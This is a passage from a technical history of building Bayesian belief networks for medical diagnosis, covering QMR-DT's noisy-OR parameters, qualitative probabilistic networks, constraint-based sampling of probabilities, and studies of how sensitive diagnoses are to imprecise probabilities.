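Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, turned the INTERNIST-1 version of this knowledge base into a belief network, QMR-DT. It has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows from diseases to findings. A patient may have any number of the diseases. The average finding has ten parents, so full tables would need at least four million numbers. With the noisy-OR rule, the network needs about 45,000: one strength per arrow, one leak per finding and one prior probability per disease. The team found a source for each of these three types of number.

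The strengths came from the frequency scores. Randolph Miller, one of the main developers of INTERNIST-1 and QMR, gave a range of probabilities for each score, and the team used the midpoint. The leaks came from a third score, import, which rated how much a finding needs an explanation. A finding with import 1 is common in healthy people and easy to disregard, while one with import 5 must be accounted for in the final diagnosis. Middleton, a physician, estimated for each of 44 findings how often one of the important diseases was responsible when the finding occurred. The team then fitted a straight line through his estimates.

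| Score | Frequency: strength of the link | Import: share of occurrences due to an important disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.92 |

The leak can then be calculated by proportion. If the listed diseases together produce a finding in 1% of patients and account for 39% of its occurrences, other causes account for the remaining 61%, and the leak is 0.01 × 0.61 / 0.39, or about 1.6%. At import 5, the same 1% gives a leak of 0.01 × 0.08 / 0.92, or about 0.09%. The actual leaks ranged from 0.153 for a rapid heartbeat (tachycardia) to 0.000000058 for findings such as a blood culture positive for the tularaemia bacterium. The straight line explained only 41% of the variation in Middleton's estimates, so individual leaks could be very inaccurate.

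Shwe and colleagues combined strengths and leaks with the formula for strengths that exclude the leak. But the frequency of a finding among patients with a disease includes patients whose finding has some other source. For tachycardia, a link strength of 0.20 and the leak of 0.153 give a probability of 1 − 0.847 × 0.8 = 0.32 for a patient with that one disease. If the 20% already included every source of tachycardia, their network overstates the probability by 12 percentage points. For most findings this makes no practical difference, since half of the leaks were below 0.0002.

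### Disease priors from hospital discharges

The team estimated the prior probabilities of the diseases from national statistics covering about 192,000 patients discharged from American short-stay hospitals in 1984. These figures describe people ill enough to be admitted to hospital, a source of possible bias that later work took up. Disease names rarely matched the official classification exactly, but about 60% of the INTERNIST-1 diseases had a close counterpart in it. Where one disease covered several codes, the team added up the discharges, and where a code was broader than the disease, they took its count as an upper limit. They replaced clearly implausible results with their own clinical estimates. The priors ranged from 0.00002 for ectopic ACTH syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder, to 0.02 for asthma, angina and diabetes.

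The team also wanted priors by age and sex, but the statistics gave only one breakdown by age and another by sex. They combined the two with Bayes's rule:

Pr(d | age, sex) = Pr(d) · [Pr(age | d) / Pr(age)] · [Pr(sex | d) / Pr(sex)]

If women make up half of all patients and 80% of those with a certain disease, being a woman multiplies the prior probability of the disease by 1.6. If people over 55 are 30% of all patients and 60% of those with the disease, being over 55 doubles it. The prior for a woman over 55 is therefore 3.2 times the general prior. The formula assumes that age and sex are independent both among all patients and among those with the disease, and Shwe and colleagues admit that these two assumptions are inconsistent.

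The statistics left out any group with very few discharges, and the team filled these gaps by subtraction. This worked for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. It had 5,000 discharges, 4,000 of them women, so the other 1,000 had to be men. For primary aldosteronism, an adrenal gland disorder, the statistics listed 3,000 discharges in total and 3,000 women, so the prior for men became zero. The team discovered the error only by accident, when they ran the case of a man with the disease and the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of zero. They replaced the zero with 1,000 men, half the smallest figure in the statistics.

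### How QMR-DT performed

The project's second paper, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991), compared the network with QMR on 23 cases from a medical education series, each with a single correct disease. The cases had an average of 18 positive and 20 negative findings. The team also ran the network with every prior set to 0.001, and again with every leak set to 0.00001. The table shows the number of cases in which each version placed the correct disease at or above each rank.

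| Position of the correct disease | QMR | QMR-DT | QMR-DT, equal priors | QMR-DT, equal leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| First five | 20 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| First ten | 21 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| First twenty | 22 | 20 | 21 | 16 |

(The paper's own summary credits QMR with 21 cases in the first five, but its case-by-case list shows 20.)

The difference between QMR and QMR-DT was not statistically significant, and Middleton and colleagues call the two comparable, but 23 cases are weak evidence that they are equal. Excluding one case in which QMR did not list the correct disease, QMR-DT ranked the correct disease higher than QMR did in four cases and lower in six. The test put both programs at a disadvantage. Physicians normally use QMR interactively, but here it got only one pass at the findings. QMR-DT had to use the older INTERNIST-1 vocabulary. To record that a patient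 had no heart murmur, for example, the team would have had to enter more than forty kinds of murmur as absent, so they entered only one common kind as absent.

The cases also did not test the network's main advantage, because none of the patients had two diseases. A simpler version that assumed a single disease ranked the correct one first in 13 of the 23 cases and in the top twenty in all of them.

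The priors made little difference. Some diseases had priors a thousand times higher than others, but when these differences were removed, the network ranked the correct disease first in only two fewer cases. Middleton and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The statistics may have matched the diseases too roughly to help, diseases may not occur in teaching cases at the same rates as in hospitals, or nearly forty findings may outweigh any prior. The 23 cases don't show which explanation is right, but if the findings outweighed the priors, morbidity tables would matter more for a patient with only three or four findings.

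When all the leaks were set to the same value, giant cell arteritis (an inflammation of the arteries) fell from first place to 352nd in the case where it was the correct diagnosis, and spasm of the oesophagus fell from 4th to 445th. This follows from the noisy-OR formula. Suppose a patient has tachycardia, and one candidate disease causes it with strength 0.5 while another does not cause it at all. With a leak of 0.153, the finding is about four times as probable under the first disease as under the second. With a leak of 0.00001, it is 50,000 times as probable, so a single incidental finding can push the right diagnosis far down the ranking. The value used for all the leaks was also far below their average of 0.0018, so the test shows the harm of leaks that are too small as much as the harm of making them equal.

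So a team could build a network of this size from existing scores, without a new survey, and the network diagnosed about as well as the program that supplied the scores. As in the Leeds trials, the ranks are weak evidence about whether the individual probabilities were accurate.

### Where causes do not act separately

In Poole and Mackworth's fire alarm example, one cause blocks another. From their probabilities of an alarm given fire alone and tampering alone, the noisy-OR rule would give a probability of 1 − 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.9985 when both are present, but the probability in their example is 0.5. No choice of strengths can fix this, because under the rule an additional cause never makes the effect less likely.

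Some blocking causes need only a small extension. Pearl proposed inhibitors that act on the combined result of all the causes. *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences* lists them as "global inhibitors". Suppose a drug suppresses fever in 60% of the people who take it, whatever the source. A patient with influenza and a kidney infection, who would have a fever with probability 0.905 without the drug, has one with probability 0.4 × 0.905 = 0.36 after taking it. The fire alarm does not fit this scheme either, because tampering can set the alarm off as well as disable it, so the builder has to ask for that row separately.

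The rule also fails when two causes work through the same intermediate step. Shwe and colleagues give the example of plasma cell myeloma, a cancer, and primary hyperparathyroidism, a gland disorder. Both raise blood calcium, which weakens the muscles. If myeloma raises calcium in 60% of patients, hyperparathyroidism raises it in all of them, and raised calcium causes weakness half the time, then the strengths are 0.3 and 0.5, and noisy-OR gives 0.65 for a patient with both diseases. But hyperparathyroidism alone raises the calcium, so myeloma adds nothing and the right figure is 0.5. QMR-DT still used noisy-OR here as a first approximation.

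The network also used noisy-OR for a patient's history. The knowledge base scored how often heart attack patients had smoked, and the network had an arrow from heart attack to smoking, even though heart attacks do not cause smoking. Under noisy-OR, every smoker's history would therefore have to be caused by one of the listed diseases or by the leak.

Drury and colleagues think the assumption of separate influences is usually too strong to represent what experts believe about complex systems. In an experiment published in 2004, Adam Zagorecki and Druzdzel compared the accuracy of experts who filled in a conditional probability table directly with that of experts who gave noisy-OR strengths. Giving strengths led to more accurate tables, and Díez's question seemed to work better than Henrion's. However, the comparison applies only to relationships that follow the noisy-OR rule, so the rule itself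 could add no error. The result supports asking fewer and simpler questions where causes act separately, but it isn't evidence that they usually do.

The other study looked for that evidence in existing networks. Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, wrote an algorithm that finds the noisy-MAX distribution closest to a given table. They applied it to three networks: Alarm, for monitoring patients under anaesthesia; Hailfinder, for forecasting severe hail; and Hepar II, for liver disease. In two of the three, a noisy-MAX closely fit as many as half of the tables, but not the rest. That is many more than one would expect by chance, and it means that the builders could have skipped many of their questions. But where an expert filled in a long table by hand, a close fit may reflect how the expert got through the rows, perhaps by combining the causes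 in a similar way, rather than how the causes combine in patients or in the weather.

A network can still reach sound conclusions when the noisy-OR rule fits some of its tables poorly. Researchers at Utrecht University built a noisy-OR version of a real hand-built network and compared the two (*An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model*). Studies of this kind have consistently found only a minor loss of performance, though later work showed that careless use of the rule can reduce performance substantially. It is safer to check each table by asking the expert about one or two rows in which several causes are present and comparing the answers with the rule's predictions. For the fire alarm, one such question would have been enough. Where the parents are not separate causes, as when a team's skill and its deadline together determine the quality of its software, builders needed other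 rules, which appeared from 2004 onwards.

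## 1990 to 1995: using orderings, bounds and signs instead of exact numbers

The noisy-OR rule reduces how many questions an expert must answer, but every answer still has to be an exact probability. A doctor who cannot say whether needle sharing gives a person a 20% or a 50% chance of HIV may be quite sure that it raises the chance, and that it is riskier than intercourse. In the early 1990s several researchers looked for ways to use such knowledge in a belief network without first turning it into exact numbers.

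Michael Wellman went furthest, replacing the probability tables with plus and minus signs in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (1988). He set out the full theory in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). There he argued that exact distributions are more precise than many applications warrant and tie a model to a narrow field. A table of frequencies from one hospital may be wrong for the next, as the builders of the abdominal pain programs found, but the direction of an effect is more likely to hold in both.

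### Signs on the arrows

Wellman's basic statement is the qualitative influence. A variable has a positive influence on its child if higher values of the variable make higher values of the child at least as likely, whatever the values of the other parents. For a two-valued variable, presence counts as the higher value. Needle sharing therefore has a positive influence on HIV if

Pr(h | n, i, c) ≥ Pr(h | ¬n, i, c)

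and if the same holds for the other three combinations of intercourse and condom use. For a negative influence the inequality points the other way. Condom use has a negative influence on HIV. It makes no difference to people who do not have intercourse, but the definition allows this, because the two probabilities may be equal.

If the child variable has several grades, the condition must hold at each threshold. Suppose a mild disease leads to no pain in 50% of patients, mild pain in 40% and severe pain in 10%, and a severe disease leads to them in 20%, 50% and 30%. From the mild to the severe disease, the share of patients with at least mild pain rises from 50% to 80%, and the share with severe pain rises from 10% to 30%, so the influence is positive. If the figures for the severe disease were 40%, 55% and 5%, pain would be more common but severe pain less common, and the influence would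 have no sign.

The arrow from fire to alarm in Poole and Mackworth's example has no sign either. Without tampering, a fire makes the alarm more likely, but with tampering it lowers the alarm's probability from 0.85 to 0.5. Wellman marked such an arrow with a question mark, which also marks influences whose direction is unknown.

### How two causes work together

Signs on single arrows leave out how causes combine, so Wellman added a second kind of statement, the additive synergy. Consider people who do not share needles, with these illustrative numbers of infections per 10,000 people:

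| | With condoms | Without condoms |
|---|---|---|
| Intercourse | 15 | 40 |
| No intercourse | 10 | 10 |

Intercourse adds 30 infections per 10,000 among people who do not use condoms but only 5 among people who do. Condom use weakens the effect of intercourse, and the two have a negative additive synergy:

Pr(h | ¬n, i, c) + Pr(h | ¬n, ¬i, ¬c) ≤ Pr(h | ¬n, i, ¬c) + Pr(h | ¬n, ¬i, c)

In the table, 15 + 10 is less than 40 + 10. The full statement also requires the same inequality for people who share needles. A positive synergy reverses the inequality, so that two causes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Any noisy-OR table has negative additive synergies. For the fever, the probabilities with both infections and with neither add up to 0.955, while the two with only one infection add up to 1.335.

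A product synergy concerns what one cause implies about another once the effect is known. Needle sharing and intercourse are independent in the HIV network, but among infected people they are not. If someone with HIV turns out to share needles, the needles probably account for the infection, and there is less reason to suspect intercourse. Pearl called this "explaining away". Druzdzel and van der Gaag express it, for each value of C, as

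Pr(i | n, h, c) ≤ Pr(i | ¬n, h, c)

Under the figures used earlier, 75% of people who do not use condoms have intercourse. If 4,000 per 10,000 needle sharers in this group are infected without intercourse, the noisy-OR rule gives 4,018 per 10,000 with it. An infected person who does not share needles has had intercourse with probability 0.75 × 40 / (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10), or 92%. For an infected person who does share needles, the same calculation with 4,018 and 4,000 gives 75%, the same as for the group as a whole.

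The share of people who have intercourse cancels out of the comparison, so the condition depends only on the table for H:

Pr(h | n, i, c) · Pr(h | ¬n, ¬i, c) ≤ Pr(h | n, ¬i, c) · Pr(h | ¬n, i, c)

The condition for product synergy is the additive condition with products in place of sums. A product synergy also needs a separate sign for each value of the effect. In a noisy-OR table the sign is zero when the effect is absent, so for an uninfected person, needle sharing gives no information about intercourse.

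### What signs can and cannot settle

A program can combine signs along the paths of a network without any numbers. Two signs in a chain multiply, and two signs on parallel paths add:

| Signs | In a chain | On parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| 0 and + | 0 | + |
| ? and + | ? | ? |

Needle sharing affects HIV infection through a single arrow marked plus, so the signs are enough to establish that a campaign against needle sharing cannot increase infections. Wellman expected signs to help in planning by suggesting useful actions, eliminating clearly inferior plans and showing the trade-offs in a decision.

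Intercourse is a harder case because it affects HIV infection by two paths. The direct arrow has a plus. The other path goes through condom use and has a minus, because intercourse makes condom use more likely (plus) and condoms make infection less likely (minus). A plus and a minus on parallel paths combine to give a question mark, so the signs don't determine whether intercourse makes HIV infection more likely.

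An expert could settle this without a number. Condoms do not change the risk for people who do not have intercourse, and people who do have intercourse run at least that risk whether or not they use condoms, so the overall effect cannot be negative. But this argument requires two rows of the table to be equal, and the minus on the arrow from C to H means only that the probability does not rise. The plus and minus signs also do not show how large either effect is, or whether needle sharing is more dangerous than intercourse.

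Question marks also spread from a variable to every variable that depends on it through an arrow with a plus or a minus. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) describes a program that starts at an observed variable and passes signs from neighbour to neighbour. A variable's sign can change at most twice, from zero to a plus or minus and then to a question mark. The program therefore finishes quickly even in a large network, but its answers are of little use if most of them are question marks.

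### Reading an arrow backwards

Diagnosis runs against the arrows, from symptom to disease, so sign programs need to reverse them. For two-valued variables this is safe. If needle sharing makes HIV more likely, then HIV makes needle sharing more likely, by Bayes's rule. Druzdzel and Henrion took the same to be true of variables with more values, and most later work followed them. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, showed that it is not. Here are Carter's figures, applied to 200 imaginary patients:

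| Disease | Mild pain | Moderate pain | Severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Moderate | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Severe | 15 | 20 | 20 |

As the disease gets worse, the share of patients with at least moderate pain rises from 38% to 63% to 73%, and the share with severe pain rises from 23% to 25% to 36%, so the disease has a positive influence on pain. But worse pain does not always indicate worse disease. At least moderate disease is present in 53% of patients with mild pain, 83% of those with moderate pain and 73% of those with severe pain.

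Carter says the mistake comes from confusing positive influence with a stronger condition, which requires that the ratio of any more severe grade of disease to any milder one never falls as pain gets worse. If this condition holds in one direction, it also holds in the other. It fails here because the ratio of severe to mild disease is 20 to 10 among patients with moderate pain but only 20 to 15 among patients with severe pain.

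Druzdzel and Henrion had used as an example a model of a space shuttle's engine, in which a probe measures the temperature near two tanks. Carter supposes that the probe is accurate but occasionally fails, and then shows a random value between 5 and 10. A reading of 4 means that the temperature is exactly 4, but with a reading of 6 there is a small chance that the probe has failed and the temperature is below 4. A higher reading can therefore make a low temperature more likely, so every plus and minus that Druzdzel and Henrion derived from a high reading has to become a question mark. Carter fixes this model by making each variable two-valued, for example by having the probe show only whether the temperature is above a critical level.

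The error matters less to builders who use signs as a guide to filling in the tables. A positive influence directly constrains the probabilities in the child's table, and the constraint is correct however many values the variables have. Only conclusions drawn backwards, from child to parent, are unsafe, and the HIV network avoids this problem because its variables have only two values.

### Sixteen unknowns

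Wellman's networks use no numbers, but someone building a working belief network eventually needs them and usually has some already. In 1995, Druzdzel and van der Gaag proposed putting every piece of information into one common form, whether it was a statistic, a range, an ordering or a sign. They used the term "semi-numerical" for information such as orderings and bounds, which limits a probability without fixing its value.

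Their starting point was the full list of combinations. The four variables of the HIV network have sixteen, and each has an unknown probability, x₁ to x₁₆:

| Parent configuration | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| n, i, c | x₁ | x₂ |
| n, i, ¬c | x₅ | x₈ |
| n, ¬i, c | x₄ | x₇ |
| n, ¬i, ¬c | x₁₁ | x₁₄ |
| ¬n, i, c | x₃ | x₆ |
| ¬n, i, ¬c | x₁₀ | x₁₃ |
| ¬n, ¬i, c | x₉ | x₁₂ |
| ¬n, ¬i, ¬c | x₁₅ | x₁₆ |

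The sixteen unknowns are never negative and add up to 1. Any probability in the network is a sum of some of them, or one such sum divided by another. For instance, Pr(h | n, i, c) is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂). Using an idea that goes back to George Boole's 1854 work on probability, Druzdzel and van der Gaag write each piece of information as an equation or inequality in these unknowns and treat it as a constraint on the possible distributions.

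| Information | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Pr(h) = 0.005 | x₁ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₉ + x₁₀ + x₁₁ + x₁₅ = 0.005 |
| 0.1 ≤ Pr(n \| h) ≤ 0.25 | x₁ + x₄ + x₅ + x₁₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.25 times the sum above |
| Pr(i) > Pr(n) | x₃ + x₆ + x₁₀ + x₁₃ > x₄ + x₇ + x₁₁ + x₁₄ |
| Pr(h \| n) > Pr(h \| i) | Pr(h, n) · Pr(i) > Pr(h, i) · Pr(n), with a sum of unknowns for each probability |

In the third row, people who both share needles and have intercourse appear on both sides and cancel.

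The positive influence of needle sharing on HIV takes four inequalities, one for each combination of I and C. For people who have intercourse and use condoms, it requires

x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) ≥ x₃ / (x₃ + x₆)

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives x₁x₃ + x₁x₆ ≥ x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. The term x₁x₃ cancels, which leaves

x₁x₆ − x₂x₃ ≥ 0

In other words, the ratio of infected to uninfected people must be at least as high among needle sharers (x₁ to x₂) as among everyone else (x₃ to x₆). The other three inequalities have the same form, for example x₅x₁₃ − x₈x₁₀ ≥ 0 for intercourse without condoms. An additive synergy between intercourse and condom use takes two inequalities, and the first expands into ten terms, each a product of four unknowns.

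Each influence also requires all eight parent configurations to have a probability above zero, because a conditional probability such as Pr(h | n, ¬i, c) has a value only if some people fit the description. Druzdzel and van der Gaag wanted to use the fact that people use condoms only during intercourse, in the form Pr(i | c) = 1. This makes x₄, x₇, x₉ and x₁₂ zero, which contradicts that requirement. Both statements are reasonable, and a builder can avoid the contradiction by writing that Pr(i | c) is at least 0.99.

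### Drawing distributions at random

Van der Gaag had already shown in 1991 how to calculate the highest and lowest values that a set of linear constraints allows for a probability. Such bounds are often too wide to help. For Pr(h | n, i, ¬c), the risk for someone who shares needles and has intercourse without condoms, the constraints in the 1995 paper allowed any value from 0 to 1.

Druzdzel and van der Gaag therefore asked how common each value is among the possible distributions. Their program draws sixteen random probabilities that add up to 1, treating every distribution as equally likely, and discards any draw that breaks a constraint. It calculates the table entries of interest from each remaining draw. The histogram of an entry over many draws is a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown probability.

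Two entries can both range from 0 to 1, but one histogram may be concentrated near 0.1 and the other near 0.8. For many decisions, the builder needs only the histogram's average. For example, if an entry is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, the chance that the next patient has the disease is 0.4.

For the HIV network, the program used four pieces of information:

- People use condoms only during intercourse: Pr(i | c) = 1.
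- Intercourse is more common than needle sharing.
- Needle sharing carries the higher risk: Pr(h | n) > Pr(h | i).
- Needle sharing accounts for 10% to 25% of infections: 0.1 ≤ Pr(n | h) ≤ 0.25.

The program collected 10,000 distributions that met all four statements and produced histograms for Pr(i) and for Pr(h | n, i, ¬c). Druzdzel and van der Gaag stressed that none of the information was directly about either probability. The histograms therefore depend partly on the four statements and partly on the assumption that all distributions are equally likely, and the assumption affects them considerably.

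### Why uniform draws are not neutral

If a stick one metre long is broken at fifteen random points, the lengths of the sixteen pieces are a random draw of x₁ to x₁₆. Pr(h) is the total length of eight of the pieces. Any eight pieces have the same distribution of total length, so Pr(h) has the same distribution as the total of the first eight, which is the position of the eighth break. That position follows a Beta(8, 8) distribution, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and lies between 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of draws.

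With no information, the method starts from a population in which about half the people have HIV, half share needles, and half use condoms. For HIV prevalence to be 0.5% or less, eight of the fifteen breaks would have to fall within the first five millimetres of the stick, which happens about once in 400 trillion draws.

The four statements do little to correct it, since none of them implies that HIV is rare. The comparison of risks might seem to help, but it does not involve the prevalence. By Bayes's rule, the odds of infection for a needle sharer are

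Pr(h | n) / Pr(¬h | n) = [Pr(n | h) / Pr(n | ¬h)] · [Pr(h) / Pr(¬h)]

The odds for someone who has intercourse have the same last factor, so it cancels in the comparison. The range for Pr(n | h) applies only to infected people and does not limit how many there are. Most of the 10,000 distributions must therefore describe populations in which a large share of people are infected.

Something similar happens to Pr(i). The first statement removes four of the sixteen unknowns, all for people who do not have intercourse. If the program draws evenly from the remaining twelve, eight of which involve intercourse, the average of Pr(i) is two thirds before any other statement applies. Without condom use in the network, it would have been one half. Some increase is reasonable, because the first statement means that everyone who uses condoms has intercourse, but its size depends on the number of combinations,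 not on anything known about people.

Adding the prevalence would not correct the table for H. No statement limits how common needle sharing is, so most draws would still put it at a tenth of the population or more. With a prevalence of 0.5%, and needle sharers making up 10% to 25% of cases, Pr(h | n) would then usually be below 1%. A rough figure for Pr(n) helps far more here than any number of orderings. When needle sharers made up 0.2% to 0.4% of the population, Bayes's rule gave 12.5% to 62.5%.

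The bias gets worse in larger networks. For a finding with ten two-valued parents, the list has 2,048 combinations, and the standard deviation of each variable's probability falls from 0.12 to 0.011. Each of the eleven variables would be present in 48% to 52% of the population in 95% of draws. A distribution meant to express ignorance therefore makes it almost certain that none of these variables is rare.

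### Hitting the constraints

Random drawing also has difficulty with exact equalities. A draw will sometimes satisfy an inequality. With all sixteen combinations available, for instance, about one draw in fifteen has Pr(n | h) between 0.1 and 0.25. But the probability that a draw satisfies an equality such as Pr(h) = 0.005 is zero. Druzdzel and van der Gaag do not explain how their program handled Pr(i | c) = 1, but it could have left out the four unknowns that must be zero. For other equalities, a program can solve the equation for one unknown and draw only the rest.

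The arrows missing from the graph also create equalities. Needle sharing is independent of intercourse, so Pr(n, i) has to equal Pr(n) · Pr(i), which the four statements in the example did not include. Random distributions over the sixteen combinations never satisfy this equality exactly. Drawing the twelve table entries directly would have avoided the problem, because any set of tables for a graph satisfies its independences.

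Druzdzel and van der Gaag knew that their program was slow and that tight constraints would make it reject nearly every distribution it drew. They therefore first use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the highest and lowest value of each unknown under the linear constraints, those that only add up unknowns. For example, with the prevalence and the range for Pr(n | h), x₅ can be at most 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00125. The program then draws only within these limits. This excludes no valid distribution, although many draws may still break the remaining constraints.

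The number of unknowns doubles with every two-valued variable, so Druzdzel and van der Gaag proposed splitting the network into overlapping groups, called cliques, and treating each separately. Every variable stays in a group with all its parents. The split also suits experts, who are more comfortable with short chains of cause and effect than with a whole field at once. It works well for a sparse network, but it doesn't help with the HIV network, whose four variables all fall in one group. A finding with ten parents also still needs 2,048 unknowns.

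Sometimes the constraints contradict each other, either because one expert is inconsistent or because two experts disagree. Druzdzel and van der Gaag saw this as an opportunity to ask again, starting with the statement that seems least reliable. They expected signs and orderings to be more reliable than numbers. Linear programming detects some contradictions at once, such as the survey estimate of 0.0008 for Pr(n) that clashed with the prevalence and with Pr(n | h) = 0.2. Random drawing cannot detect them, because when no draw satisfies the constraints, the constraints may be contradictory or just so tight that few draws would satisfy them.

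The 1995 program was a prototype written as an illustration. Druzdzel and van der Gaag did not try it with an expert or compare its histograms with a table of known true values, so the paper gives no evidence of how accurate the resulting numbers are. The common form for constraints has lasted better than the uniform draws. Later researchers combined orderings with small data sets, which can show that a disease is rare.

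### Replacing signs with numbers step by step

In *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2002), Renooij and van der Gaag used signs as a first step toward the tables. The expert first puts a sign on every arrow, which takes much less effort than giving numbers. The builder then checks how the network responds to observations. If a positive blood test makes HIV less likely in the network, a sign or an arrow is wrong, and the builder can correct it before anyone spends hours on probabilities. Next, the expert fills in the tables for a few related variables, and the builder checks again. They repeat this until every variable has its table.

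Between the first step and the last, some variables have tables and others only signs. Renooij and van der Gaag call this a semi-qualitative network. To reason with both at once, they convert each into a range for the difference that a parent makes. A plus is a difference between 0 and 1, a minus between −1 and 0, and a question mark between −1 and 1. A finished table gives a narrower range. In their example, a variable B has two parents, A and C:

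| | C present | C absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A absent | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The presence of A raises the probability of B by 0.2 when C is present and by 0.4 when C is absent, so the range for A's influence on B is 0.2 to 0.4. The presence of C lowers the probability of B by 0.3 when A is present and by 0.1 when A is absent, so the range for C's influence is −0.3 to −0.1. Ranges multiply along a chain and add across parallel paths, as signs do.

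Numbers can settle a conflict that signs could not. Renooij and van der Gaag illustrate this with an invented network of fourteen variables, A to N, and ask how observing B affects the others. With signs alone, three of the variables, H, I and N, have a question mark. B affects N through K, which raises L and lowers M, and both L and M raise N. Once the tables for this part of the network are ready, the ranges are as follows:

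| Path to N | Change in L or M | Effect of L or M on N | Change in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through L | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Through M | −0.36 to −0.28 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.18 to −0.08 |
| Both | | | 0.02 to 0.32 |

The range for N no longer includes zero, so B makes N more likely. Several of the other tables were still empty.

Ranges lose information, however, even where every number is known. Among people who do not share needles, intercourse directly adds between 5 and 30 infections per 10,000, and condom use changes the number by between −25 and 0. Intercourse raises the probability of condom use by 0.25, so the path through condoms contributes between −6.25 and 0. The total is between −1.25 and 30, so its sign is still unclear. The exact calculation, which averages over condom use, shows that intercourse raises the infection rate. People who have intercourse have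 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 40 = 33.75 infections per 10,000, compared with 10 for those who don't. For such cases Renooij and van der Gaag recommend a method that Wellman and Chao-Lin Liu published in 1998, which returns to the full tables only for the variables on the conflicting paths.

Working with ranges can also take much longer than working with signs, because a range may change every time the program reaches the variable by a new path. Renooij and van der Gaag limit the number of changes and then use only the sign. This makes the answer less precise, but it is never wrong if the variables are two-valued.

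They did not time an expert on a real network, so we don't know how much work the procedure saves. In their invented network, H and I still had question marks after eight of the fourteen variables had tables. The conflict lay in the paths through F and G, so a builder who cared about H would ask the expert for the tables for F and G next.

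## From 1995: how exact the numbers have to be

An expert has to make about five choices in a reference gamble to produce one probability, but can say "about 20%" in a few seconds. If the rough answer leads to the same conclusions from the network, the gamble wastes the expert's time. Henrion had asked in the 1980s when rough probabilities would do. By the mid-1990s, critics argued that belief networks were impractical because nobody could supply so many numbers precisely enough.

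### Random errors in a network for liver disease

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) tested the objection in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, using networks that diagnose liver and bile diseases. They changed the probabilities that stood for each frequency score, added random errors to the probabilities, cut the grades of diseases and findings from four to two, and tested the networks on patients with diseases the networks did not include. Cutting the grades had no significant effect, and the other changes lowered performance only modestly.

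A companion paper by Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, describes the random errors in detail. The networks came from CPCS, a knowledge base related to QMR that the team had converted in much the same way. CPCS has 365 variables, too many for the algorithms of the time, so the team extracted three subnetworks, one with 42 variables and two diseases, one with 146 variables and three diseases, and one with 245 variables and four diseases. The tables follow the noisy-OR rule, so their numbers are strengths, leaks and priors.

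Adding an error directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1. The team therefore took the base-10 logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), added a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and converted the result back to a probability. With σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so it becomes 0.98 or 0.29. The team tried σ = 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 3, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by a thousand.

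They added random noise to the strengths, the leaks and the priors separately, making ten random versions for each combination of network, type of number and σ. With the three originals, this made 273 networks and 291,200 runs. The team generated simulated patients from the full CPCS network, so they knew which diseases each one had. Each patient's findings arrived in five stages, from the first complaints to biopsy results. The score was the average probability that a network gave to the presence of a disease when the patient had it and to its absence otherwise.

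With all the findings and no errors, the score averaged 0.978. Errors lowered it at every level of σ, but the drops were small relative to the size of the errors. Errors in the strengths mattered most and made the networks miss diseases, while errors in the leaks mainly produced false alarms.

The noisy-OR formula explains the missed diseases. With a strength of 0.5 and a leak of 0.01, a finding is 0.505 / 0.01 = 50.5 times as probable with the disease as without it. If an error changes the strength to 0.1 or 0.9, the ratio becomes 10.9 or 90.1. Ratios from different findings multiply, so the appropriate average is the geometric mean, √(10.9 × 90.1), or about 31, which is lower than 50.5. Errors in strengths therefore weaken the evidence for a disease on average, even when they are too high as often as too low.

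### Why the score changed so little

How exact the numbers have to be depends partly on the score. Suppose that 70% of the patients with certain findings have a disease. Network A gives each of them a probability of 0.7. Network B gives a random half of them a probability of 1 and the rest 0.4. Network C gives all of them a probability of 1.

| Network | Average probability given to the truth | Brier score (lower is better) |
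|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 0.21 |
| B: 1 or 0.4 at random | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| C: always 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

B's errors cancel in the average, so it scores as well as A. Henrion and colleagues used a similar comparison to argue that symmetric errors in a probability don't matter over many cases. But the same score ranks C first, although C is certain about every patient and wrong about three in ten. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their score could reward a network for departing from the correct probabilities. The Brier score, which they did not use, separates A from the other two.

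Their second explanation does not depend on the score. When there are many findings, most conclusions lie close to 0 or 1, where errors change them very little. Dividing the odds by three lowers a conclusion of 0.99 to 0.97, but it lowers one of 0.5 to 0.25.

### Varying one number at a time

The noise experiments disturbed hundreds of numbers at once, so they could not show a builder which ones to worry about. Sensitivity analysis does this by varying one number and following one conclusion. (It has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a medical test.)

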